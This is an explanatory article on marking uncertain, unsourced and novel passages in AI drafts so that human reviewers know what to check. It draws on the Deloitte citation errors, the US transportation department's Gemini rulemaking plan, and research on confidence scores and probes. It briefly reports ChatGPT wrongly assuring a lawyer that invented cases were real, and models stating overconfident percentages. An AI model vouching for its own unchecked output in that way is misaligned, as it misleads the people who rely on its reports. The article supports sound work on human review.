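# Flagging uncertain, unsourced and novel passages in AI drafts for human reviewers

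## What is an annotated AI draft, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An annotated AI draft is a document that a language model has written, with marks on the passages that most need a human check. These marks, called flags, can be coloured highlights, labels, margin comments or scores beside sentences. The reviewer checks the draft before the approver signs it, and in a small office the two are often the same person. The documents are ones that somebody has to answer for, such as reports, briefings, contracts and regulations.

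Flags are meant to help reviewers keep up with AI models, which can write in minutes what a careful reader needs hours or days to verify. The person who approves a draft is still responsible for all of it.

### Drafting and reviewing in government

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days. Complex rules can now take months or years. At a demonstration the month before, more than 100 employees were told that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The presenter seemed unworried that the output might contain false statements,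 since staff would be there to catch them. One employee understood that the job would become to "proofread this machine product".

The sample Gemini produced that day resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing that sets out an agency's planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The department also has fewer people left to notice such omissions. Since the change of administration, it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 attorneys.

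The plan is well documented, but there is much less evidence that a Gemini draft has become law. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment, and the one rule that a staff member described as an AI draft, for the Federal Aviation Administration, was still unpublished. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) repeats the plan as reported and adds that the Treasury has disclosed a tool that can pick out regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents. In July 2026 the Transportation Department's deputy secretary described a narrower use. He credited AI with speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract, according to *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency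 questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

A clearer case of errors reaching print comes from Australia. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that applies to welfare recipients with "mutual obligations". Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the alleged errors included references to non-existent academic sources, and that Deloitte would refund part of the fee.

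Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released under freedom of information law. Just before delivery, the team had used generative AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, both of which look like clerical jobs. For the citations, staff pasted in the full source list and the draft citations and asked for output in the house style. Some of the citations that came back were wrong. A newspaper asked about four of them, two books under the name of Lisa Burton Crawford and articles under the names of Carolyn Adams and Terry Carney. According to the media enquiry that DEWR published, the newspaper's lead came from a welfare academic. One of the faulty references included page numbers, 47–9. Such a footnote looks the same as a sound one, so it took a reader who knew the field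 to spot the problem.

DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) now includes a note about "a small number of corrections" to references and footnotes. The new version removes more than a dozen errors, according to the Australian news outlet Region.

Deloitte gave two accounts of the review. In its September letter, it maintained that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. In an apology to the department six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Both statements can be true if a review took place but fell short of the firm's own rules. The difference matters for flags because they help only if someone reads them. A reviewer who read the footnotes but missed four bad ones might have caught them if each citation that nobody had looked up had been marked, but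 if nobody was reading the footnotes properly, the marks could have been missed too.

### Three kinds of flag

The following paragraph is invented. It comes from an imaginary briefing to a town council, with the flagged passages in bold.

> The council should license night deliveries by drone from next spring. **About 38 per cent of parcels in the district travel less than five kilometres**, so the saving in van traffic would be large. Residents near the two trial sites raised few objections, **according to a 2024 survey by the county noise office**. **An operator that breaks the noise limit three times loses its licence at once, with no right of appeal.**

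| Flagged passage | Label on the flag | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The 38 per cent | Low confidence | Find the figure in an independent source, then keep, correct or delete it |
| The 2024 survey | Source not verified | Open the survey and confirm both that it exists and that it supports the sentence |
| Loss of licence without appeal | No precedent found | Decide whether the council wants this rule and has the power to make it |

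A doubtful figure is a question of fact that somebody with the right table can settle in a few minutes. An unchecked source takes longer, because a noise office's survey may exist but not have asked residents about objections. The licence clause may contain no mistake, and a council can choose to be the first to adopt such a rule. The flag is there so that the council makes that choice knowingly, instead of adopting a penalty without realising that a model put it together from parts of other rules.

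Each kind of flag needs its own method. A system can flag uncertain passages using the model's own probabilities, unsourced passages by searching for the cited document, and novel passages by comparing the draft with earlier rules.

The weakest reasoning in the paragraph is the inference from short parcel journeys to a large saving in van traffic, because parcels on short trips might already share a van. The system did not flag this inference. A reader cannot tell whether the system examined the sentence and found nothing wrong, or never checked the inference because it only examines numbers, citations and legal provisions.

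### Who has proposed flags

The fullest early statement of the idea is *Co-audit*, a Microsoft Research paper by Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023). They describe work with generative AI as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, receives a response and then audits it, which means reviewing it systematically and deciding whether to accept it. The paper coins "co-audit" for any audit in which a tool helps the human. It argues that hallucinations persist despite much research, and that responses get harder to check as they grow more complex. It adds that a reader cannot make sense of an AI error by asking what the writer was trying to do, as they could with human prose.

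The sixth of the paper's ten design principles, "Prioritize the user's attention to most likely error," summarizes the case for flags. The paper's example is an experimental search tool that coloured measurements according to the model's confidence in them. Accenture and MIT have since run an experiment with highlighting in AI text. Another principle, to ground outputs by citing reliable sources, is relevant to unchecked references. None of the ten covers provisions that are simply new, so the novelty flag needs a separate justification.

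Gordon and colleagues also raise some of the objections. In their first principle, they warn against relying on the language model alone to audit itself, citing the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases in its draft motion were real, was told that they were, and was fined by the judge. They also expect people to over-rely on a co-audit tool when its scope and accuracy are unclear, and they advise designers to state explicitly which types of error it covers. The van-traffic sentence shows why that advice matters. Gordon and colleagues developed the principles and warnings in an internal workshop and later discussions. They call the list preliminary and present the risks as hypotheses for others to test.

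Official guidance that asks for flags is harder to find. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers tools that turn a spoken consultation into clinical notes, tells organisations to make sure users review and approve any output before acting on it. It also calls for ongoing audits of the documentation. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* warns staff that AI output isn't always accurate or complete and makes them responsible for determining whether it is reliable. These instructions make clear who is responsible for the review, but they don't help a busy reviewer decide what to check first.

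### How much people check without being asked

Flags would add little if reviewers already examined AI text closely. The largest recent evidence comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which collected 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message from two public collections of chat logs. In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message engaged with it. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of those pairs, and continued without doing either in the rest.

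That figure is an imperfect guide to how reviewers behave. It counts users as accepting a claim if they looked it up without saying so and then continued, which pushes the rate down. It also leaves out users who copied the text and left, as someone with a finished draft would, which pushes the rate up. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it only sends the question back to the system that made the claim. A language model sorted the messages, and one human coder agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels.

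Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the 10 per cent with the most scrutiny. This group included 14.0 per cent of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2 per cent of those that began with a writing request. The comparison is unadjusted, but a plausible reason for the difference is that faulty code fails when someone runs it, while no similar test exposes a faulty paragraph.

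The answers often gave users little to check them against. A word-pattern detector flagged about 32 per cent of the qualifying answers as invoking research, experts or some other authority. In a small audit, the detector was right roughly two times in three. Only 1.33 per cent of the qualifying answers contained a written web address, though the saved records may have lost links that users saw on screen.

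An experiment can show whether a false statement ends up in the finished work, which the logs do not show. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 participants from two universities to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip using a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. They measured overreliance, or accepting incorrect AI output, by how much of the misinformation influenced the final submissions. Participants who overrelied most tended to skip the careful first reading of the task and to paste in whole sections. Some hesitated over a false answer, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then used the answer anyway. The participants were mostly young people doing short tasks, and they did not have to sign the work, so their habits may be worse than a professional's,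 or just easier to record.

Carelessness only partly explains why people leave AI output unchecked. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* pointed out in May 2026 that double-checking can take up the time the tool saved. It also cited a March 2026 paper in which service workers skipped validation mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Flags address the time that checking takes, but they do much less in an office where nobody cares about errors.

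### Measuring flags and reviewers

Suppose the full drone briefing contains 10 real errors. The system places 15 flags, and 6 of them mark errors, each a different one. Flag recall, the share of real errors that carry a flag, is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. Flag precision, the share of flags that mark a real error, is 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent. Flagging every sentence would bring recall to 100 per cent but wouldn't help the reviewer decide what to check. Novelty flags fit these measures awkwardly, because a flag that correctly marks an unprecedented clause still counts against precision if the clause is what the council wants.

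Detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds, and it should be stated separately for flagged errors, unflagged errors and drafts without flags. For example, a reviewer might find 5 of the 6 flagged errors in a briefing and 1 of the 4 unflagged ones. An equally skilled colleague reviewing the same briefing without flags might find 5 of the 10 errors, including 2 of the 4 that the system missed. The flags raised the total from 5 to 6, but the reviewer who had them found fewer of the errors that the system missed.

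Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated system gives 20 figures a confidence of 80 per cent each, about 16 of them should be right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good recall. If the system flags only figures below 70 per cent confidence, it will miss all of the roughly 4 wrong ones in that group.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's cue, or to assume that nothing is wrong when the machine gives no cue. A reviewer shows this bias by deleting the 38 per cent figure because it is highlighted, without looking it up, or by passing over the van-traffic sentence because it is not highlighted.

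The central worry about annotated drafts is that reviewers may check unflagged text less carefully. If that text contains serious errors, a reviewer with flags could approve a worse document than a reviewer without them.

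## How can a system find the claims and sources that need checking?

Most systems that flag doubtful claims split the draft into small pieces, score each piece, and flag those whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. They differ mainly in where the score comes from, which may be the model's own probabilities, a confidence level the model states, a comparison of several versions of the text, or a detector trained to recognise errors. For cited sources, the system has to search instead.

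### Splitting a draft into claims

A sentence often makes too many claims for a single score. "The council licensed 14 drone operators in 2023, two of them based abroad" makes claims about a number, a year and the location of two operators, and perhaps only one of these claims is wrong.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared scoring by sentence with scoring by claim. They asked five language models to write biographies and collections of facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract individual claims, about 25 per text, and check each one against the subject's Wikipedia article. Depending on the model and the topic, 65 to 79 per cent of the claims were right, but only 35 to 58 per cent of the sentences were, because one wrong claim makes a whole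 sentence wrong.

Bouchard and colleagues compared scoring methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a worse score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best method for each set of texts reached between 0.67 and 0.80 on claims and at most 0.72 on sentences.

Splitting a draft into separate claims can hide errors that lie between them. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to highlight anything doubtful in AI-written texts. The users highlighted words, sentences, whole passages and the links between statements. One noticed that something was described as observed in 1054 and, later in the same text, as first detected in 1968. A system that scores each claim alone can miss a contradiction like that, as well as the van-traffic inference in the drone briefing.

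### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some providers let developers see the chosen token's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 100%, and lower numbers mean less probable tokens.

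Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these numbers into a score for each word:

> word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability of the word's tokens)

If the "38" in the drone briefing is one token with a log-probability of −1.2, the model gave it a probability of exp(−1.2), or about 0.30, and its uncertainty score is 0.70. When a name spans several tokens, averaging their log-probabilities can hide one doubtful token. For example, a surname made of three tokens with log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2 and −2.1 has an average of −0.8 and a score of 0.55, although the last token alone would score 0.88.

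The method needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. But they describe the next token, which can be improbable for reasons unrelated to truth. The briefing's sentence begins "About 38 per cent", but it could have begun with "Roughly", "Around" or "Some". These words share the probability between them, so each may look doubtful even though the choice doesn't affect accuracy. A token can also be highly probable when the claim is false. Once a model has written "the county noise office's annual", the word "survey" may be close to certain, even if the office has never run one.

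Token probabilities can work better in translation. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a translation model 10 times with random parts of its network switched off, and measured how much each word's log-probability varied. This variance matched the places that professional translators corrected better than error detectors trained on human judgements. The source text fixes the meaning of every sentence, so a translation has far fewer acceptable choices for the next word than a briefing written from a short prompt. The technique also requires control of the model's network, which a customer of a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

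### Confidence that the model states

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model for one. Villavicencio and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to attach a percentage to its whole answer. In another version, the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. Asking works with any chatbot because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. A model can also express doubt in words, by writing "probably" or "I don't know".

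When a model states its confidence as a percentage, that percentage is itself generated text, and it tends to be too high. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods of measuring uncertainty often still overstate confidence in wrong answers. Bouchard and colleagues found in their tests that stated confidence separated right claims from wrong ones less well than checking whether other versions of the text agreed.

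Neither kind of score works well as a probability. Bouchard and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a score and the accuracy of claims with that score. Most of their claim-scoring methods rarely got the gap below 10 percentage points. They conclude that the better scores are useful for ranking claims but much less useful for estimating probabilities. A reviewer can therefore use the better scores to decide what to check first.

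### Agreement across repeated answers

If a model has no reliable figure for short parcel journeys, it may give a different one each time somebody asks. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how widely they spread across the groups. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, use 10 answers and this formula:

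> H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in one group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose six of ten answers give the share of short journeys as 38 per cent, three give 52 and one gives 20. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give about 2.30. Because "38 per cent" and "thirty-eight per cent" fall into the same group, a difference in wording no longer counts as doubt.

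Long texts are harder because a person or model must first turn each claim into a question. Bouchard and colleagues found that this often fails. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor," the obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian and a writer, so the answers can differ without any being wrong. Asking whether she was an actor reveals the expected answer. The best of these question-based methods, which included semantic entropy, reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65 on single claims.

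A more direct method did better. For the drone briefing, the system would generate 10 more briefings from the same prompt. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, would then estimate the probability that each briefing implies the 38 per cent claim. The average of these probabilities is the claim's confidence score. If three briefings gave 0.9 and seven gave 0.1, the score would be 0.34. This method came first or within 0.01 of first in all 10 combinations of model and topic that Bouchard and colleagues tested. Checking 25 claims against 10 extra drafts takes 250 comparisons, in addition to generating the drafts, but using more than five extra drafts brought almost no improvement.

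The researchers found that about 72 per cent of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash were right. When they removed the half of the claims with the lowest scores, about 90 per cent of the rest were right. In a text of 100 claims, flagging that half instead would catch about 23 of the 28 errors, a recall of about 82 per cent. About 46 per cent of the flagged claims would be wrong, which is the precision. Recall is high because half the claims are flagged, and the unflagged half would still contain about five errors.

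### Errors that come with confidence

Comparing answers can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If all 10 briefings give the same false figure, semantic entropy is 0 and the claim looks safe.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors in open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly many times, then put the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a request written in a child's voice, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. Even at the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers counted as confident. The researchers found confident errors whether they measured certainty by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy.

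Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make it more confident in its errors. In one comparison, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. *HACK* (2025) also reports confident errors in instruction-tuned and larger models.

The range of 10 to 40 per cent doesn't transfer directly to briefings and contracts, because the researchers chose prompts that induced errors, the answers were short, and the models were small. They also excluded questions on which a model had learned something false, and a model could be just as confident in those errors.

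Confident errors may make up a growing share of all errors. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models increasingly say when they don't know something, so most remaining errors are stated without a hedge. Uncertainty measures are least likely to detect these errors. A model could therefore make fewer errors overall while its flags catch a smaller proportion of them.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

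While a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can collect activations from texts whose errors they already know and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the wrong passages from the right ones. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability.

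In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect invented details such as names, dates and citations. They trained the probes on labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which searched the web for each detail in a large set of AI-written texts and marked it as supported or not. Each detail gets the score of its highest-scoring token. If only the last digits in "born in 2002" are wrong, an average would dilute the signal with the scores of the correct tokens.

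The table compares methods for flagging wrong details in long texts written by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. LongFact is a set of requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench is a set of medical questions that the probes were not trained on. Obeso and colleagues set each method to flag 10 per cent of the correct details and measured what share of the wrong ones it caught. Random flagging would catch 10 per cent of the wrong details. The precision figures are an added calculation that assumes one detail in 10 is wrong.

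| Method | Recall, LongFact | Recall, HealthBench | Precision, LongFact, if 1 detail in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | 30% | 24% | 25% |
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 30% |
| Linear probe | 65% | 65% | 42% |
| Probe with small trained additions to the model | 72% | 71% | 44% |

When a draft contains fewer errors, a larger share of the flags are false alarms, and reviewers spend more of their time on them. In a draft with 1,000 names, dates and references, of which 100 are wrong, the best probe would flag 72 of the wrong details and 90 of the right ones, a precision of about 44 per cent. If only 20 were wrong, it would flag about 14 of them along with 98 right ones, and precision would fall to about 13 per cent.

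Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough for practical use. The training labels contain errors, and the probes target invented details, so they can miss a sentence that falsely connects two real organisations.

An office that uses a commercial model usually can't see the model's activations, but it could run the finished draft through an open model and read that model's activations instead. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when tested on text from another. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise what is true in a larger one's writing. This is a problem for an office that wants to check a leading commercial model with a modest open one.

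Hussain and Kantarcioglu give a broader reason for caution about published accuracy figures. They tested 22 detection methods on 12 models and six collections of examples. In four of the collections, the prompt contained the correct answer alongside the false one. On one of these, a simple comparison of word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model, so a detector with a similar result may only be picking up differences in phrasing. On HaluBench, a collection without this flaw, two trained probes still averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, while every method that needed no labelled examples scored near chance. This fits the pattern in the table, where training on known errors works better than relying on the model's own uncertainty.

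### Turning scores into flags

Bouchard and colleagues flag a claim when its confidence score falls below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the parcel claim, which scored 0.34. Choosing the threshold is the difficult part.

One approach is to minimise the total number of mistakes, counting missed errors and false alarms equally. Simhi and colleagues used this rule, but found that it let more of the confident errors through when they kept the natural mix of right and wrong answers, because wrong answers were rare. They switched to equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In a draft where 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, a system that flags nothing is right about 95 per cent of them, and adding flags could lower that figure. Counting missed errors and false alarms equally makes little sense for a contract or a regulation, where a missed error may do far more harm than an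 unnecessary check.

Another approach is to set the number of flags by how much time the reviewer has. If there is time for 15 checks, the system flags the 15 lowest-scoring claims. This works even when the scores are poorly calibrated, as long as they rank the claims well. However, an excellent draft gets as many flags as a terrible one, so the reviewer can't judge a draft's quality by the number of flags.

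Villavicencio and colleagues let readers choose how uncertain a word must be before it is highlighted. This is flexible, but a reviewer in a hurry can hide most of the flags by raising the threshold.

### Checking sources

Before relying on the noise office's survey in the drone briefing, a reviewer needs to know whether the survey exists, whether the briefing reports it accurately, and whether it is good evidence. A system can help answer each question, but a survey that passes one check can still fail the next.

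A program can check whether a cited source exists by looking up a book in a library catalogue, an article in a journal's index or a report on the publisher's website. It should match the author, title, year and page numbers together, because a false reference can attach a real scholar's name to a book she never wrote. Failing to find a source is weaker evidence than finding one, because a real source, such as a local survey, may exist only on paper or in an unindexed file.

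Obeso and colleagues tested the automated labelling system they used by planting errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and having Claude check the details on the web. Claude found 729 of the 904 planted errors, a recall of about 81 per cent, but also flagged about 16 per cent of the unchanged details. At those rates, if one detail in 10 were wrong, only about 36 per cent of its flags would be correct. The test used general facts, many of which are probably easier to look up than an obscure footnote. When the search turned up too little information to decide, the researchers counted the detail as invented, which helps to catch fabrications but penalises genuine sources that are hard to find online.

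**Does the source say what the draft claims?** A support-checker compares the claim with the source and estimates whether the source supports it. For this, researchers often use RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports results on RAGTruth as F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. A probe that reads another model's activations averaged 0.763, and a competing detector reached 0.792. An F1 of 0.763 could mean, for example, 80 per cent recall with 73 per cent precision. The probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from two models whose output was only about 10 per cent faulty. A checker with that score might catch 70 per cent of the errors while only 28 per cent of its flags were right. Combining methods raised F1 on those answers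 to between 0.56 and 0.58.

Simply asking a model to judge can be much worse. With one untuned prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418 as a judge, which is below chance. *Grounding Probes* attributes this to a prompt that didn't suit the model, so a better one might help. An office that writes its own checking prompt would need to test it on examples with known answers before trusting it.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu got far worse results on the same collection, RAGTruth. All 22 methods they tried had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. They used a sample of 500 answers and trained on four-fifths of it, whereas *Grounding Probes* trained on the collection's own training set. They also averaged the activations over each whole answer, which could hide a single unsupported phrase. These differences may explain why their trained probes failed, but the amount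 of training data can't explain why methods that need no training also failed. The probes that did better were trained and tested on examples whose errors were marked under the same rules, so they could partly be learning the annotators' habits. For now, a support-checker's score on RAGTruth is a poor guide to how it would perform on a council's own documents.

**Is the source good enough?** A real survey whose findings match the briefing's claim exactly can still be bad evidence. For example, the noise office might have questioned 12 people, all invited by the drone company. A system can extract the survey's sample size, date and funder, check for a correction or retraction, and put what it finds in the flag. The reviewer has to decide whether the survey is strong enough to justify a licensing rule, because that takes a judgement about the rule as well as the survey.

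A label such as "source verified" is therefore ambiguous, because it may mean only that a link opened. A reviewer who takes it to mean that the source supports the sentence could skip the most important check.

### Products that mark claims and sources

Google built flags of this kind into its Gemini chatbot as a feature called "double-check response". Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* explained that the user chose the feature from a menu below an answer, and Gemini then searched the web for content similar to or different from each statement. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a guide to designing AI products, presents the feature as an example of showing uncertainty visually.

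The colours were less clear than they looked:

| Marking | What Google said it meant |
|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that was probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or the statement wasn't meant to be factual |

The feature marked a statement orange if other sources contradicted it or if the search couldn't find it. For the drone survey, a contradiction would be a reason to delete the sentence, while a failed search would be a reason to phone the noise office. Unmarked text was just as ambiguous because it included factual statements that the system couldn't assess. The feature also skipped tables and code, so a reviewer would have seen no orange marks in a table of invented figures.

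A green mark on a passage in Gemini's answer showed that something similar appeared on the web, but the match could be another page repeating the same mistake. Google also warned that the linked page was not necessarily the one Gemini had used to write the answer.

Google appears to have withdrawn the feature. The newer version of its help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer mentions double-checking in its title or instructions. This change is the main evidence, because Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app do not mention a removal in the entries from September 2025 to July 2026. The help page now describes a button that opens a list of sources and related links, for answers that have any. The links may relate to only parts of an answer, and the page does not mention marking statements that a search contradicts or fails to find.

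Developers building their own flags can use uqlm, an open-source toolkit that Bouchard and colleagues at the American healthcare company CVS Health released with their methods. It scores individual claims by comparing repeated answers, so it can rank the statements in a draft without a web search. It doesn't look up the draft's references, and a false claim that appears in every answer will still get a high confidence score.

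## How can a system point out provisions that are new or unusual?

A system finds new or unusual provisions by comparing the draft with older text. Factual uncertainty scores can't identify these provisions, because the score can be low for a clause that no earlier law or contract contains. For example, if somebody asks a model for strict rules on drone noise, every version it writes may revoke an operator's licence after three breaches, with no right of appeal. An uncertainty score based on agreement between the versions would not flag that clause.

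Familiar text can also be wrong. An old by-law might have a clause that sends complaints to an office the council closed years ago. If a model copied that clause word for word, a comparison with earlier by-laws would not flag it.

A new provision needs a decision from the approver rather than a fact check, so a useful novelty flag shows the closest older provision and how the draft differs from it.

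### Choosing what to compare the draft with

The simplest comparison is with the previous version of the same document. A program marks every insertion and deletion, as a word processor does when it tracks changes, but it does not flag an odd provision that appears in both versions. This method also works badly when a model has rewritten the whole document, because the program will mark nearly every line.

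The text of a draft that amends existing law may reveal almost nothing about its effect. For example, a bill might say only that "must" replaces "may" in section 12 of an Act. To show the effect, the system has to find section 12, make the replacement, and display the result beside the current law. If its copy of the Act is out of date, the comparison will be wrong.

A system usually checks a contract against a standard template. It splits the draft into clauses, matches each one to the template clause on the same subject, and reports any that differ, have no match or are missing from the draft. If the council's standard supplier contract lets either side leave with 30 days' notice and the draft requires 90, the flag can show both figures. But if the template itself contains a strange clause, the system will treat that clause as normal in every contract.

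When no template exists, a system can search earlier documents for similar text. The US Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, has such a tool, the Text Analysis Program. It finds bills with similar text across different Congresses, and the service has been developing it since 2011, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*. A novelty flag would use the same kind of search but mark provisions whose best match is poor.

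A poor match shows only that the collection contains nothing close. The provision might be common in another country, or in old by-laws that nobody has scanned. "No close match in 4,000 by-laws since 1990" would therefore be a better label than "no precedent found". A good match can mislead too, because a collection of bills includes many that never became law.

### Small changes of wording

Similarity scores have a serious weakness in legal text, where one word can change what a provision does. Suppose the rules for the council's drone trial contained this sentence:

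> The council may suspend an operator's licence after three breaches of the noise limit within twelve months.

One simple measure of similarity counts the words that two sentences share:

> similarity = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the first sentence + words in the second)

The original has 17 words. If a model changes only "may" to "must", the two sentences share 16 words and score 32 ÷ 34, or 94 per cent. The table compares that change with two others.

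| New wording | Similarity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "must" replaces "may" | 94% | The council can no longer excuse an operator, even if a faulty sensor caused a breach |
| "within twelve months" disappears | 90% | Three breaches spread over ten years can cost an operator its licence |
| "If an operator breaks the noise limit three times in twelve months, the council may suspend its licence." | 69% | Almost none |

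A system that flags anything below 80 per cent would flag the harmless rewrite and pass both changes that matter. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the harmless rewrite has the lowest score.

Many systems instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These are better at recognising paraphrases, but two long sentences that differ only in "may" and "must" can still have very similar embeddings. A safer design uses similarity only to find the matching provision, then compares the parts that carry legal effect. For each provision, the system would record who acts, whether they may or must, what triggers the action, and any time limit, exception or appeal. It would flag a change in any of these, however high the similarity score. The system could still record a part wrongly, so the flag should show both original sentences.

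Familiar wording in British bills can hide an unusual effect. Bills commonly require people to "have regard to" guidance, which leaves them some choice. *Democracy Denied?*, a November 2021 report by the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, describes how the Ivory Bill and the Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Bill gave ministers power to issue guidance that was in effect compulsory. The committee, which examines the powers that bills give ministers to make law without a new Act, called this "camouflaging legislation as guidance". For the Ivory Bill, the government accepted that nearly all the requirements belonged in regulations. A search for similar text could easily have matched either power to hundreds of ordinary guidance powers.

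### Missing provisions and unusual combinations

To find omissions, a system has to check which parts of an older text have no counterpart in the new draft. Checking each new sentence for precedent isn't enough, because if a model drafts a licensing scheme without an appeal, every sentence may still have a close precedent. Gemini wrote a sample rule for the US Department of Transportation that seemed to lack the regulatory text itself, and comparing it with a template might have caught the problem. Since an omission leaves no words to highlight, the system needs to flag it elsewhere, such as in a list at the top of the draft.

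A clause of a familiar type may be unusual only because it lacks a customary limit. One clause of the Healthcare (International Arrangements) Bill let ministers amend or repeal any Act ever passed, for specified purposes. Bills often include powers to adjust other Acts, but the minister conceded that such powers usually come with a restriction on which Acts they reach, or with a schedule of amendments already identified. The government later put a time limit on some of the bill's powers.

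Unusual combinations of provisions are even harder to detect. Suppose one provision of the drone rules lets the head of the noise office set the noise limit, another makes a new limit effective on publication, and a third removes an operator's licence after three breaches. Each is fairly ordinary, but together they let one official put an operator out of business within days by lowering the limit. A system that compares provisions one at a time would flag none of them.

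Checking every combination of provisions would produce too many results to read. A draft with 60 provisions has 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 possible groups of three. A system could narrow these down by following definitions and cross-references, since provisions that use the same defined term are more likely to affect each other. It could also look for combinations that experts already distrust. For example, under the Lords committee's guidance, a bill may create a criminal offence and may leave details to regulations, but the department must explain why if regulations will set the maximum penalty. Checking only for known combinations would miss any that nobody has thought of.

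### Lists of unusual provisions in New Zealand and the UK

Some governments have long required officials to point out unusual provisions in the bills they write. In New Zealand, a disclosure statement accompanied most government bills from 2013 to June 2026. The New Zealand Treasury's *Disclosure Statements for Government Legislation* (2013) explained how departments should complete one. Its fourth part asked about features that deserve attention:

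- compulsory acquisition of private property
- charges that resemble a tax
- retrospective effect
- strict liability, or a reversed burden of proof, for offences
- immunity from civil or criminal liability
- significant decision-making powers
- powers to make delegated legislation, including power to override an Act

Question 4.9 then asked whether the bill had any other provisions that were "unusual or call for special comment". A department that answered yes had to identify the provision, say what made it unusual, describe its purpose and explain why it was better than the alternatives. Those four items would make a good specification for a novelty flag. The Treasury called the question a "catch-all" and acknowledged that it relied on subjective judgement.

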